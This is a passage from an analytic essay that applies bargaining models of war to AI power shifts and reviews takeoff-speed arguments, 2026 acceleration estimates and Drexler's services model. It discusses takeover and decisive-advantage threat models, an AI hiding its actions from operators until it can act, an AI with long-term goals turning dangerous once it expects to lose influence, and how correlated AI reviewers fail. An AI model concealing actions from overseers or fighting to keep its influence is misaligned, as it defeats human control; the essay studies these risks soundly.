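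The condition can also hold when neither side is growing stronger. Powell's later article *War as a Commitment Problem* considers two sides that each do better by striking first. A side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If fighting destroys a tenth of the prize and both sides are patient, peace fails when striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points. A commitment race has the same form, since a party that keeps negotiating gives the other time to bind itself.

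A stable balance can be dangerous too if it is expensive to maintain. Powell cited a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ready for a Soviet attack indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A side in this position may prefer one costly attempt to remove the threat over paying for deterrence forever, even if deterrence works.

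### Bargaining over the sources of power

In the worked example, the odds shift by themselves, but in many bargains over AI, the parties are dividing up a source of power. A company that wins computing capacity, data or government contracts can bargain harder later. We might expect this to make peace harder, because each concession can lead to further demands.

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) found that bargaining over such objects need not lead to war. In the main model, side A proposes a division of territory in each period, and side B either accepts or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. As long as small gains change the odds only slightly, A always demands just enough to leave B indifferent between accepting and fighting. B accepts each time, and they never go to war.

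Suppose that A's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that a war would do B damage equal to the value of the whole territory for one period. A then takes another 1% of the territory in every period. If territory had no effect on power, A would take 10% at once and then stop. B therefore resists harder when concessions weaken it, but starting from an equal division, it still loses everything after 50 periods.

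B acts rationally throughout. It keeps most of its territory in the early periods and discounts the later losses so heavily that the whole path is worth about 4 to it, the same as a war at the start. B eventually disappears, but the outcome is peaceful and efficient in the economist's sense.

The long-run outcome depends on how much each side's chance of winning a war changes with the territory it holds. The table uses Fearon's formulas with the same discount factor and cost of war. The first column shows how many percentage points A's chance of winning rises for each extra 1% of the territory it holds, when the division is close to equal.

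| Rise in A's odds per extra 1% | A starts with | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 50% | A gains ground until it holds 70%, then stops |
| 0.5 points | 90% | A gives ground until it holds 70%, then stops |
| 1 point | 50% | A holds everything after 50 periods |
| 2 points | 50% | A holds everything after 26 periods |
| 2 points | 30% | A gives ground until it holds only 10% |

When the odds of winning a war depend only weakly on territory, the side that makes concessions loses territory faster than it loses strength. At some point it would rather fight than give up more, and the division becomes stable. When the odds depend strongly on territory, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. Even though A makes all the offers, it must then concede territory to B to avoid a war if A starts out weak. A keeps its last 10% only because so little territory isn't worth a war to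 B.

Fearon showed that this pattern holds under almost any bargaining procedure in which both sides can choose to fight in each period, as long as the division keeps moving in one direction. The model has only two sides, and Fearon cautioned that coalitions could change the outcome when there are more. The weaker parties might combine against the one that is growing.

For the incremental-bargains view, the more precise question is whether many small bargains would leave control divided or pass it all to one party. If a little more computing capacity makes its owner only a little harder to resist, control should settle into a rough balance. If it lets the owner build better AI, which then helps the owner win much more capacity, small early gains could lead to one party controlling everything. The second case resembles gradual disempowerment, except that the winner seeks control deliberately.

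Peace in Fearon's model depends on the odds of winning a war changing smoothly. A river or mountain pass may give whoever controls it a sudden military advantage, and the side asked to give it up may prefer war. War can also break out if the sides cannot divide the prize finely enough. In Fearon's version, sides that are patient enough may fight over a sudden advantage of any size, but Powell traced this to how the model represents the losses from war. If war destroys a fixed fraction of all benefits, only a large jump in the odds is certain to cause war. If that fraction is a tenth, the jump must be at least 11 percentage points.

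### When a slow shift is still too fast

In Krainin's (2015) model, relatively slow shifts in power can also cause a preventive war if they persist for long enough, and the war may come only after a delay. The earlier results seem to support the rule that a slow enough shift is safe, but that rule does not hold in this model.

A variant of the worked example shows how this can happen. The discount factor is now 0.99 instead of 0.9, so the whole flow is worth 100. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 5, so together they lose a tenth of the total. The declining side again starts with a 60% chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 55 to it. Its chance falls by two percentage points per period for ten periods, as in the peaceful case.

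The most the rising side can credibly offer is the entire flow for ten periods, which is worth about 9.6 today. After those ten periods it can secure 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 by fighting, so it will leave the declining side no more than 45, which is worth about 40.7 today. The declining side can therefore expect at most 50.3 from peace, compared with 55 from fighting, so the cumulative shift over ten periods leads it to fight. Powell's condition would not predict this fight if applied to one period at a time, because the first step shifts power by only about 1.6 while the surplus is 10.

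The difference is due to patience. The same shift of two points per period did no harm when each side discounted the next period by 10%, because the declining side cared little about its distant weakness and a few periods of generous payments could make up for it. A very patient side has much more to lose from a permanent decline, and the payments available in any one period are small compared with that loss.

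Patience therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of model. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the reputation threshold eleven times as high, which discourages aggression by an actor whose position is stable. For an actor in steady decline, the same change can lead to a fight where a peaceful deal was possible before. An AI system with very long-term goals might be a reliable partner while it expects to keep its influence, but become dangerous once it expects to lose it, even slowly.

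Krainin's finding about delay also makes a peaceful record harder to interpret. Suppose the 0.2 drop in the original example is still ten periods away. Until just before the drop, an offer of 0.5 per period is enough to keep the declining side from fighting. Then no feasible offer is enough, and it fights. An observer would have seen only successful small bargains up to that point.

### Bargaining over the speed of the shift

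All of the fights above happen because the sides can bargain over benefits but not over the shift itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) drops this restriction. The sides divide territory, as before, and also the resources that determine who would win a war, so the rising side can give up some of its future strength today. Chadefaux proved that war never occurs in this model, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been.

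In the worked example, the rising side could agree to slow its growth so that the declining side's chance of winning falls by 0.05 per period for four periods instead of by 0.2 at once. The declining side would then need 5 − 0.9 × 4.5 = 0.95 now, which is just within what the rising side can offer. Slowing down is in the rising side's interest because it would get a future worth 5, instead of at most 4 from a fight.

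States have made bargains of this kind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up a building program that would have overtaken the British navy, and the agreement involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, placed two industries essential for war under a common authority, partly to reassure France about Germany's recovery. The first partition of Poland in 1772 restored a balance of power at a third party's expense. Austria feared Russia's gains against Turkey and received a share of Polish territory to offset them. Chadefaux argues that such bargains are more common than the record suggests, because states often hold back before anyone has to ask them to.

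The cases show that rivals sometimes limit their own power, but they don't show how often such limits prevented a war. Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without the naval treaty. Chadefaux also identified several reasons bargaining over power can fail, and most could easily apply to AI.

The rising side must have something it can give up in the right amount. It can scrap ships or move troops, but it cannot give back experience or knowledge, and a first nuclear weapon is hard to divide. Chadefaux thought this problem was less serious than it looks, because knowledge is usually of little use without material resources, which a state can reduce instead. Similarly, an AI developer could offset a better training method by accepting a limit on its chips. This becomes harder if each new method sharply reduces the number of chips the developer needs.

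The two sides may also differ in patience. When the same asset provides both benefits and power, as territory does, a rising side that cares little about the future will not give up much today to reassure a patient rival. In Fearon's model, both sides discount the future equally and avoid war. Chadefaux showed that war can occur in that model if their patience differs.

Having more counterparties can make the problem worse. A state that weakens itself to reassure one neighbor also becomes weaker against all the others. In Chadefaux's three-sided model, this loss can be large enough that the state prefers fighting the first neighbor to reassuring it, and the danger grows with the number of other neighbors. The model is very simple and excludes alliances. Still, it gives another reason why many counterparties may not keep the peace, because each party has more to lose by slowing down.

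Domestic politics can also undo a bargain. In 1930, Japanese Prime Minister Hamaguchi was the target of an assassination attempt after signing a naval agreement that many on the right considered a betrayal. Even a leader who sincerely accepts limits cannot guarantee that a successor will keep them. Company managers face a similar problem if the board or investors can replace them.

### Taking the prize in slices

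In Fearon's model, both sides know exactly how far A can go before B fights. Real aggressors have to guess, and their victims don't know where the demands will end. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) models an aggressor that changes the situation first, leaving its rival to accept the result or retaliate. The rival is unsure whether more demands will follow and can respond with sanctions or other measures short of war.

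In the model, five conditions favor this approach. Maass illustrated them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain and Russia's actions in Georgia and Ukraine between 2008 and 2014.

| Condition | Florida, 1810–1819 | Georgia and Ukraine, 2008–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation would cost the rival a lot | Spain was already struggling to hold its American empire | The United States feared a military confrontation with a nuclear power |
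| The rival can't easily reverse the change | By 1818, American troops had taken every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine | Russian forces quickly occupied the disputed areas |
| The slice costs the aggressor little | Washington sent a single agent to encourage revolt in West Florida | The takeover of Crimea was largely bloodless |
| The aggressor can calm fears of further demands | American presidents blamed private adventurers and offered Spain a firm border | Vladimir Putin blamed local "self-defense groups" |
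| The aggressor expects further gains | The United States later annexed Texas and California | Russia backed separatists in eastern Ukraine after taking Crimea |

An aggressor may also go ahead when it expects punishment, if its rival cannot reverse the result and the prize is worth more than the penalty. Maass thinks this explains Russia's seizure of Crimea, for which Russia probably expected sanctions. Russia's prime minister later put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, though Russian leaders had probably expected less.

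Maass chose both cases because they fit the model closely, so they illustrate the conditions but do not test them. In 2022, after the article appeared, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine fought back. An aggressor that has made small gains for years may still make a large demand or misjudge what its victim will tolerate.

The same conditions could arise in AI without any use of force. A company might build its system into a public service before regulators have decided whether to allow it. If removing the system would disrupt the service, regulators would bear most of the burden of reversing the change. The company could also present each extension of the system as a minor upgrade.

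To deter such moves, Maass recommends taking measures in advance, such as fortifying likely targets, and having a range of punishments that the defender can use without much harm to itself. The aim is to make the aggressor, rather than the defender, decide whether to escalate. For AI, requiring approval before deployment would do this better than a power to order a system's removal afterward.

### Early commitment under fast and slow shifts

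The speed of the shift determines how much a party in a commitment race loses by taking more time to think. In the worked example, waiting one period lowers the declining side's fighting value from 5 to 3 when the shift is fast, but only from 5 to 4.8 when it is slow. If another period of thought would improve the declining side's eventual commitment by 0.5, it should wait in the slow case and commit immediately in the fast one.

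When power shifts fast, the rising side instead gains from delay, and its most useful commitment is a reassuring one. If it could bind itself to give the declining side 0.55 forever, the fight in the example would not happen. Software that makes promises binding would therefore solve Powell's problem, but it would also make aggressive commitments easier to believe. The outcome depends heavily on which kind of commitment the parties learn to make first.

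Suppose a declining side and a rising side are dividing a total of 10, both can make binding commitments, and each would lose 1 in a fight. After the odds have shifted, fighting is worth 3 to the declining side and 5 to the rising side. The remaining 2, which is what they would lose together by fighting, goes to whichever side commits first. If both commit to claiming most of it, they fight. The more destructive a fight would be, the more one side can gain by committing when the other has not, whether power is shifting quickly or slowly.

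Slow shifts mainly help by giving the parties time, but they can also create a different reason to commit early. A side facing salami tactics knows it will not want to fight over any single slice, so it may try to commit in advance to resisting even the smallest one. This can work well if the rival sees the commitment in time. If the rival has already committed to taking the slice, the two can end up in a major conflict over something neither cares much about.

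The pressure is strongest where small gains greatly change the odds of winning. In the case from Fearon's model where each extra 1% of the territory raises A's chance of winning by two points, the tipping point is 40%. If A starts with 41%, it eventually takes everything, but if it starts with 39%, its share shrinks to 10%. An aggressive commitment that wins A 2% of the territory at the start could be worth almost as much as victory in a decisive confrontation.

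## Continuous takeoff: growth arguments and measured progress

If AI improves in small steps, power may never shift suddenly enough to give anyone a reason to fight or to commit early. The best-known argument for small steps is AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from useful to far more capable than people.

### Christiano's argument

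Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling happens before any four-year doubling is complete. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output now doubles about every 25 years, which works out to growth of roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%.

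A "slow" takeoff would still be very quick by ordinary standards. Christiano expected only a few years between AI that could support 50% annual growth and AI that could support 100%. AI would also change the world earlier than in a fast takeoff, because the weaker systems that came first would already have large effects.

Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That system would allow almost as much military power and almost as fast growth. The extremely capable system would therefore arrive in a world full of very capable ones and add only a little to what they could do.

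If this is right, a rival a few months behind the leader has a system nearly as good. The leader can't simply overpower everyone else, and several rivals together may be stronger than it is. The leader also needs to trade. In a later exchange, Christiano pointed out that companies let others use their technology for money, which they spend on developing more. A company that kept its discoveries to itself would lose the income it needs to buy computing power and other companies' technology.

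Human evolution seems to be a counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours but have had far less effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers work directly on making AI useful. A quality that people deliberately optimize tends to improve steadily.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of fast takeoff, rejected this answer when he and Christiano debated the essay in 2021. He accepted that every powerful system has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the effect. For instance, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, its builders had a pile that was almost good enough. Regulation could also keep weaker AI from affecting output much, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes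 months.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has a reason to act. The two systems might be only hours apart in development. The step from the first to the second matters in the same way as the mountain pass in Fearon's model.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer-term forecast on which they disagreed, and found one about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance below 4%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. If we treat the two forecasts as fair representatives of the two views, this result should shift the odds toward Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about four. But it mainly shows that one ability improved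 faster than Christiano expected. World output hasn't yet doubled within a four-year or one-year period, so the central prediction remains untested.

### Smooth growth can still be fast

A smooth growth curve can still fail Christiano's test for slow takeoff. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about 1% to 100% of human output, so the total roughly doubled then too. With a little growth in human output as well, the takeoff counts as slow.

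If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, total output can double in a year that begins with AI producing only 12.5% as much as humans. Over the previous four years, AI had added an eighth to the economy. This takeoff counts as fast, although output grows continuously.

Revenue roughly indicates which case is closer to the present. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd estimated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If AI output kept growing at the more recent rates until it rivaled human output, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. But growth usually slows as an industry gets large, and revenue measures output imperfectly.

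The speed of progress also determines how much a given delay matters. A developer six months behind has about 71% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but less than 2% if it doubles every month. So even if Christiano's argument is right, rivals stay close only if the delay between them is short compared with the doubling time.

### Can a gradual takeoff still have a single winner?

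In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He asked how large a lead would have let one power conquer everyone else during the real Industrial Revolution, and guessed 30 years. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He thought Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. The equivalent lead is three years at 10 times the speed and about four months at 100 times.

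A company could get that far ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private discoveries is ahead of each rival. He expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly while research became many times faster. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors or a parent company could support the leader for several years while it sold little. On this basis he estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

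One reader doubted the German example. The Germany of 1939 depended on fuel, steel and trade that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks might have run out of gas. Similarly, a developer with much better algorithms may gain little from them if it can't get enough chips and electricity.

Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake in the argument, which had assumed that a lead measured in time would not shrink when research sped up. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that nobody else has. If the field produces 100 ideas a year, rivals need a year to catch up, but at 1,000 ideas a year they need only about five weeks, even if none of the leader's ideas leak.

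He compared two identical cars entering a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, which stands for public research, the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. When the field produces 1,000 new ideas a year, a leader that makes 10% of all discoveries and shares none of them gains 100 private ideas a year. It would need about ten years to build a one-year lead. Kokotajlo concluded that the original argument was wrong, but still thought a short lead would be enough if anyone could keep it.

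However, the lead needed for domination may also shrink. A 30-year lead at 100 ideas a year amounts to 3,000 ideas, as does a three-year lead at 1,000 a year. If dominating the world takes 3,000 private ideas, a leader with 100 is far short at any speed, and its prospects depend on how quickly it can add more. A company that makes 30% of all discoveries and keeps them secret, while its rivals share everything, would need ten years to collect 3,000 if the world produced 1,000 ideas a year, but only one year if it produced 10,000. Kokotajlo thought that a 30% share of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

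A lead can be measured by the number of private ideas, which determines how large the advantage is, or by the time rivals need to catch up, which determines how long the leader has to use it. Five weeks could be long enough to break into a rival's computers but not to build chip factories or equip an army.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed more about companies than about states. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. But he argued that a company with more computing power than everyone else would already have to account for a large part of the world's spending. A government can avoid this by taxing a fast-growing economy to pay for a secret project that sells nothing. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government to control it, since it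 could use AI to lobby and campaign far more effectively than anyone can now.

### Is progress still on trend?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had staff working there from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of their findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

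The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

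A faster trend is compatible with continuous takeoff, because progress can speed up without a sudden jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the results of public models alone could fit an unchanged rate of progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic restricted access in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. When unreleased models are included, the rate itself appears to have risen.

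METR also measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had previously estimated that this length doubled every 5.5 months. In April, Kokotajlo revised the figure to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Doubling every 5.5 months multiplies the length by about 4.5 in a year, and doubling every 4 months multiplies it by 8. Part of the revision came from a new version of METR's measure rather than from faster progress.

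### How far apart are the developers?

Companies still overtake one another. By Todd's estimate, OpenAI's revenue has grown three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. At those rates, a company with a tenth of its rival's revenue would catch up in a little over two years. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. They give customers and smaller states an alternative to the leader, though a weaker one.

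These comparisons mostly cover public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. If Anthropic really is moving twice as fast as before while some rival has kept to its old pace, Anthropic's lead over that rival would grow by a year every year, and outsiders could easily miss it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this is to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In 2019, Kokotajlo predicted that leading companies would "go quiet" early in a takeoff, hoarding their discoveries while still benefiting from everyone else's. Anthropic hasn't gone quiet in that sense, since it still sells its models and gave METR unusual access, but it is keeping private the kind of knowledge that a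 lead in ideas depends on.

Theft could narrow such a lead. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that if an American company soon trained an AI that could replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. That would be a more serious leak than Kokotajlo's 2019 argument allowed for. Such a theft would leave more than one strong party to bargain with, but also shift power between states very suddenly.

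### AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano's argument concerns the gap between one system and the next, which could shrink to weeks if AI did most of the research. Anthropic has published a graph of the share of its research and development done at various levels of AI automation. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

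In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's own research work is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

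Small changes in the overall pace can hide very large changes in research work. Cotra showed this by working backward from METR's estimate. Overall progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

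Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and AI can't supply more of it simply by thinking faster. In a simple model where labor and computing power matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labor. Keeping up that pace takes still more, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Cotra roughly estimated that labor would have to speed up tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic staff informally report. A tenfold speedup means each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

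The result depends heavily on the assumption about experiments, and the staff reports are subjective. A rise in code output is even weaker evidence. METR's Thomas Kwa noted that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise code output only up to a limit. For a researcher who used to spend half the day coding and needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, the limit is twice the original output. A larger increase means the proportions have changed. Researchers may now be testing ideas they would once have skipped, without finding good ones more often.

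METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

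Whether the acceleration continues matters more than its present size. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of former progress takes six months. If the pace then doubled with each further year's worth, the next would take three months and the one after that six weeks, so infinitely many steps would fit into one year. Real progress would hit physical limits first, but it could become extremely fast before then without any sudden jump. If instead discoveries get harder quickly enough to cancel the extra research effort, the pace levels off.

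### Current forecasts

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's findings to mean that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
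|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software improvements alone can drive an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
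| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extend recent trends at Anthropic or use METR's estimate directly. If the true acceleration is 1.4-fold and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI has sped up progress only about 1.3-fold. The full model also gives a later date if it must match an estimated 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026.

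Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, where the acceleration keeps compounding, superintelligence arrives within a year.

The AI Futures Project's expectations for when coding will be fully automated moved later and then earlier within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put that milestone three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. METR's estimate came three months later, and even the most aggressive version of the model had given it less than a 4% chance.

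The group's scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, has done better than many critics expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. They also expected training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless AI's own research compensated. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that the speedup from AI itself is five months ahead of the scenario.

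Other forecasters mostly expected less progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of an imminent slowdown, but someone who correctly predicted 18 months of rapid improvement could still be wrong about an explosion.

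### What this does to the incentive to commit early

The evidence here supports the claim about many counterparties better than the other three claims behind the incremental-bargains view. Several developers are near the frontier, and the models that anyone can download are not far behind. But this could change without anyone noticing, since the strongest models and the most useful discoveries are private.

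The claim that power shifts slowly looks weaker than it did a year ago. Under Powell's condition, the danger depends on how much power shifts before the parties can bargain again. At twice the old pace, a law that takes two years to pass must deal with what used to be four years of progress. Smooth progress doesn't solve this problem unless bargaining speeds up too.

Continuous progress helps to divide the stakes among many models, because no single model is much better than the one before. It helps less if one of those models starts to improve itself rapidly, since control over that model might then be worth more than control over all the earlier ones. A threshold of the kind Yudkowsky described would have the same effect.

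How much the parties value future dealings depends on what they believe about takeoff, even if they are wrong. In the earlier reputation example, the discount factor was 0.9 and aggression was worthwhile only for a stake above 90. Suppose an actor also thinks that each year brings a 50% chance of AI so powerful that its present counterparties stop mattering. The discount factor falls to 0.45 and the threshold to about 8, so aggression is worthwhile for a stake of 10. If the actor puts the chance at only 10% a year, the threshold is about 43, and aggression for the same stake is not worthwhile.

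This calculation is the same whether the actor expects itself or a rival to win, since its reputation loses its value either way. A company or state that believes the shorter forecasts therefore has a reason to make aggressive commitments now, and its rivals have a reason to do the same if they think it believes them. A slowdown that everyone could verify would weaken this incentive by making the future worth more. If a developer slowed down in secret, its rivals would have no reason to change their plans.

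## AI as a set of services: the design argument and deployed systems

In Kokotajlo's disaster scenario, two AIs make binding commitments early and meet years later. This requires each AI to be a single agent whose goals last for years. Eric Drexler thinks advanced AI could do everything people want from it without any such agent. If he is right, the AIs themselves may have no reason to enter a commitment race.

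### How the model works

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, began with AI research itself. Researchers define problems, design networks, choose training settings and test the results. If AI gradually takes over human tasks, it will take over these too. In 2019, software could already search for better network designs, though people still had to decide what it should search through. Each task that researchers automate speeds up the remaining work, so progress can become very fast even if no system ever rewrites itself.

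This research produces AI services that each do a bounded job. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use this knowledge only to translate the text it was given, and its job would end when the translation was done. It would not need to contain the tools used to build it, so its developers could test a stable product before releasing it. Drexler also expected services to stay narrow because abilities that a job doesn't require waste computing power.

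The services collectively have general ability because some of them develop new services. When a customer wants something that no existing system can do, development services clarify the request, propose designs, build and test a system, and monitor it in use. The collection can grow until it covers every task a general-purpose AI could do. Drexler argued that nobody would then gain much by building one powerful agent with its own goals.

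Drexler argued that such a stock of services does not amount to one big agent, because services can compete for the same job or look for errors in each other's work, and a customer can consult one without the other. These checks work only if the services really differ. If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous flaws, only 1% of flaws get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when the reviewers are copies with the same blind spots.

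### Why control would divide into many decisions

Drexler wrote mainly about design and safety, but his account of medical research shows how his model would divide control. Some AI systems would develop techniques, and others would run experiments or compare funding proposals, so no single AI would have the whole task of curing cancer. Managers would allocate the money, physicians and patients would choose treatments, and regulators and legislatures would set limits.

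A hospital that buys a diagnostic service must decide which supplier to use, which records the service may read and who pays if it misses a tumor. It can also decline to renew the contract. Far less is at stake in each decision than in control over AI as a whole, and a supplier that mistreats one hospital still has to sell to others. The reputation threshold restrains aggression best under these conditions.

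People might still hand all these decisions to AI. Drexler expected this where speed matters most, as in missile defense or high-frequency trading. In long-term strategy, quality matters more than speed. A system that could choose well could also offer a person several good options, so senior leaders would gain little by giving up the final choice. This seems plausible for a head of government, but less so for a purchasing manager with 10,000 contracts to approve.

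The model doesn't guarantee that power stays divided. Drexler accepted that AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, and that rapid progress driven by proprietary tools could put one group far ahead. He also noted that an ability that is enormous by today's standards may give no advantage over rivals who have it too. The model is therefore a reason to expect small stakes and many counterparties only if the best services spread widely, and it gives no reason to expect power to shift slowly.

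The design argument does not rule out dangerous agents either. Services that can build almost any system can also build an agent with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thought somebody would probably build such an agent unless others actively prevented it. In 2023 he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably." He hoped that equally capable services for detecting and containing them would already exist by then.

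### Language models and the return of the general system

Drexler had expected many specialized systems. By 2023, a single language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this considerably weakened his argument that combining such broad abilities in one system would be needlessly complicated. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected developers to build them. A language model could also play the part of an agent planning world conquest if prompted.

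He still thought the services model described AI well. Developers use extra training and instructions to fit a general model to a narrow role, so the same model can provide thousands of different services. He knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable group of task-focused ones. He expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, malicious or power-seeking people.

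This defense changes what "many services" means. In the 2019 version, a translator lacked the ability to plan a takeover, whereas a general model instructed only to translate has that ability. Only its training, its instructions and its limited access keep the general model to its task.

### Do agents outcompete services?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs before anyone built a single superhuman agent. But he saw a dilemma for the model, because more powerful services are harder to make safe and weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

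One reason is that many tasks are hard to divide among separate services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Machine learning had also tended to do better when systems learned their own internal structure than when people designed the parts. And if many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to build them once.

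The last point has held up very well, since general language models now do the work of many specialized systems. The point about splitting tasks looks weaker. Developers do divide large software projects among agents that pass instructions and files to each other, although this creates new problems.

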